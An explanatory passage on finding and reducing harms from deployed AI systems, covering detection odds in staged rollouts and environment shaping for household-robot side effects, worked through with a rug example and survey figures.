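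How much a company learns from each stage of a release depends on the share of harms it detects. If the calendar assistant leaks a private appointment in 1 of 100,000 requests, a first stage of 100,000 requests (1% of the planned 10 million) has a 63% chance of including at least one leak. If the company relies on complaints, and only one leak in 200 leads to a complaint it can act on, its chance of learning about a leak in the first stage is about 0.5%. Even after all 10 million requests and about 100 leaks, that chance is only 39%. A monitor that catches 80% of leaks would raise the chance of detecting one in the first stage to 55%.

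Each stage of a rollout also has to last longer than it usually takes to discover a harm. If a company expands access every two weeks but needs 54 days to find a harm, it will have expanded access three times before finding it. The first users also need to resemble the later ones. If nobody in the trial office has children at school, the trial may not reveal that 3 p.m. meetings cause trouble for parents.

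### Changing the surroundings

Once a company has traced a harm, it can retrain the system, add a rule, or have the system learn a penalty from feedback. A user usually can't do any of these, but may be able to change the system's surroundings, for instance by rolling up a rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein provide an algorithm for this approach, environment shaping, and recommend it for side effects that people discover after deployment.

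The robot first plans its task and shows the person a few sample routes. The person estimates the harm these would cause. If it is more than they will tolerate, they choose the change ω with the highest utility:

*U*(ω) = (harm before the change − harm after it) − cost of the change

The robot then plans again. If the change would prevent it from doing its task, or slow it down by more than an agreed amount, the person undoes the change and tries another. The person stops when the remaining harm is tolerable, when no change is worth its drawbacks, or when they have tried every change.

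In the simulated version, dirtying the rug has a penalty of 5, covering it with a protective sheet costs 0.2 per unit of area, and removing it costs 0.4. For a rug of 10 units and a single trip that would dirty it, the options are:

| Change | Harm left | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the rug | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Remove the rug | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The person covers the rug with a sheet. If the rug had an area of 30 units, the sheet would cost 6, and letting the robot dirty the rug once would be better. If the robot made the trip every day, the household could spread the cost over many trips, and the sheet would be worthwhile again.

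Covering the rug with a sheet doesn't change the robot's plan, because the robot tracks only its own position and whether it is pushing the box. So nobody has to retest the software. The sheet also prevents the harm when every route crosses a rug, which a penalty for crossing rugs can't do.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared environment shaping with feedback in simulations on a 15-by-15 grid. In the simplest feedback, a person disapproved of individual actions and the robot stopped taking them. This was no better at reducing harm than doing nothing, because the robot often replaced a bad action with an equally bad one. Feedback worked better when the robot used it to predict which other actions the person would dislike. With environment shaping, the person needed at most five sample routes to find a change that prevented the harm. However, the simulated person knew the exact penalty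 for every effect, which real owners don't. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein left it to later work to check whether people would choose the same changes as the algorithm.

In the survey, 74% of respondents said they would lay a protective sheet for a household robot, and 64% of those, or just under half of all respondents, would pay $10 for it. For the car, 92.5% said they would install a sensor that slows it down near potholes. These figures measure stated intentions among people who would own the machine and benefit from it.

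Often somebody else has to make the change. Bob can mark his school run as busy in the shared calendar, and the assistant will probably stop suggesting 3 p.m. This takes him a minute, but he has to know that an assistant reads his calendar, and he is preventing a harm that another person's software causes. Services Australia also changed the surroundings when it took the Medicare portal offline, which kept other agents out but closed the portal to everyone who had been using its public statistics as intended.
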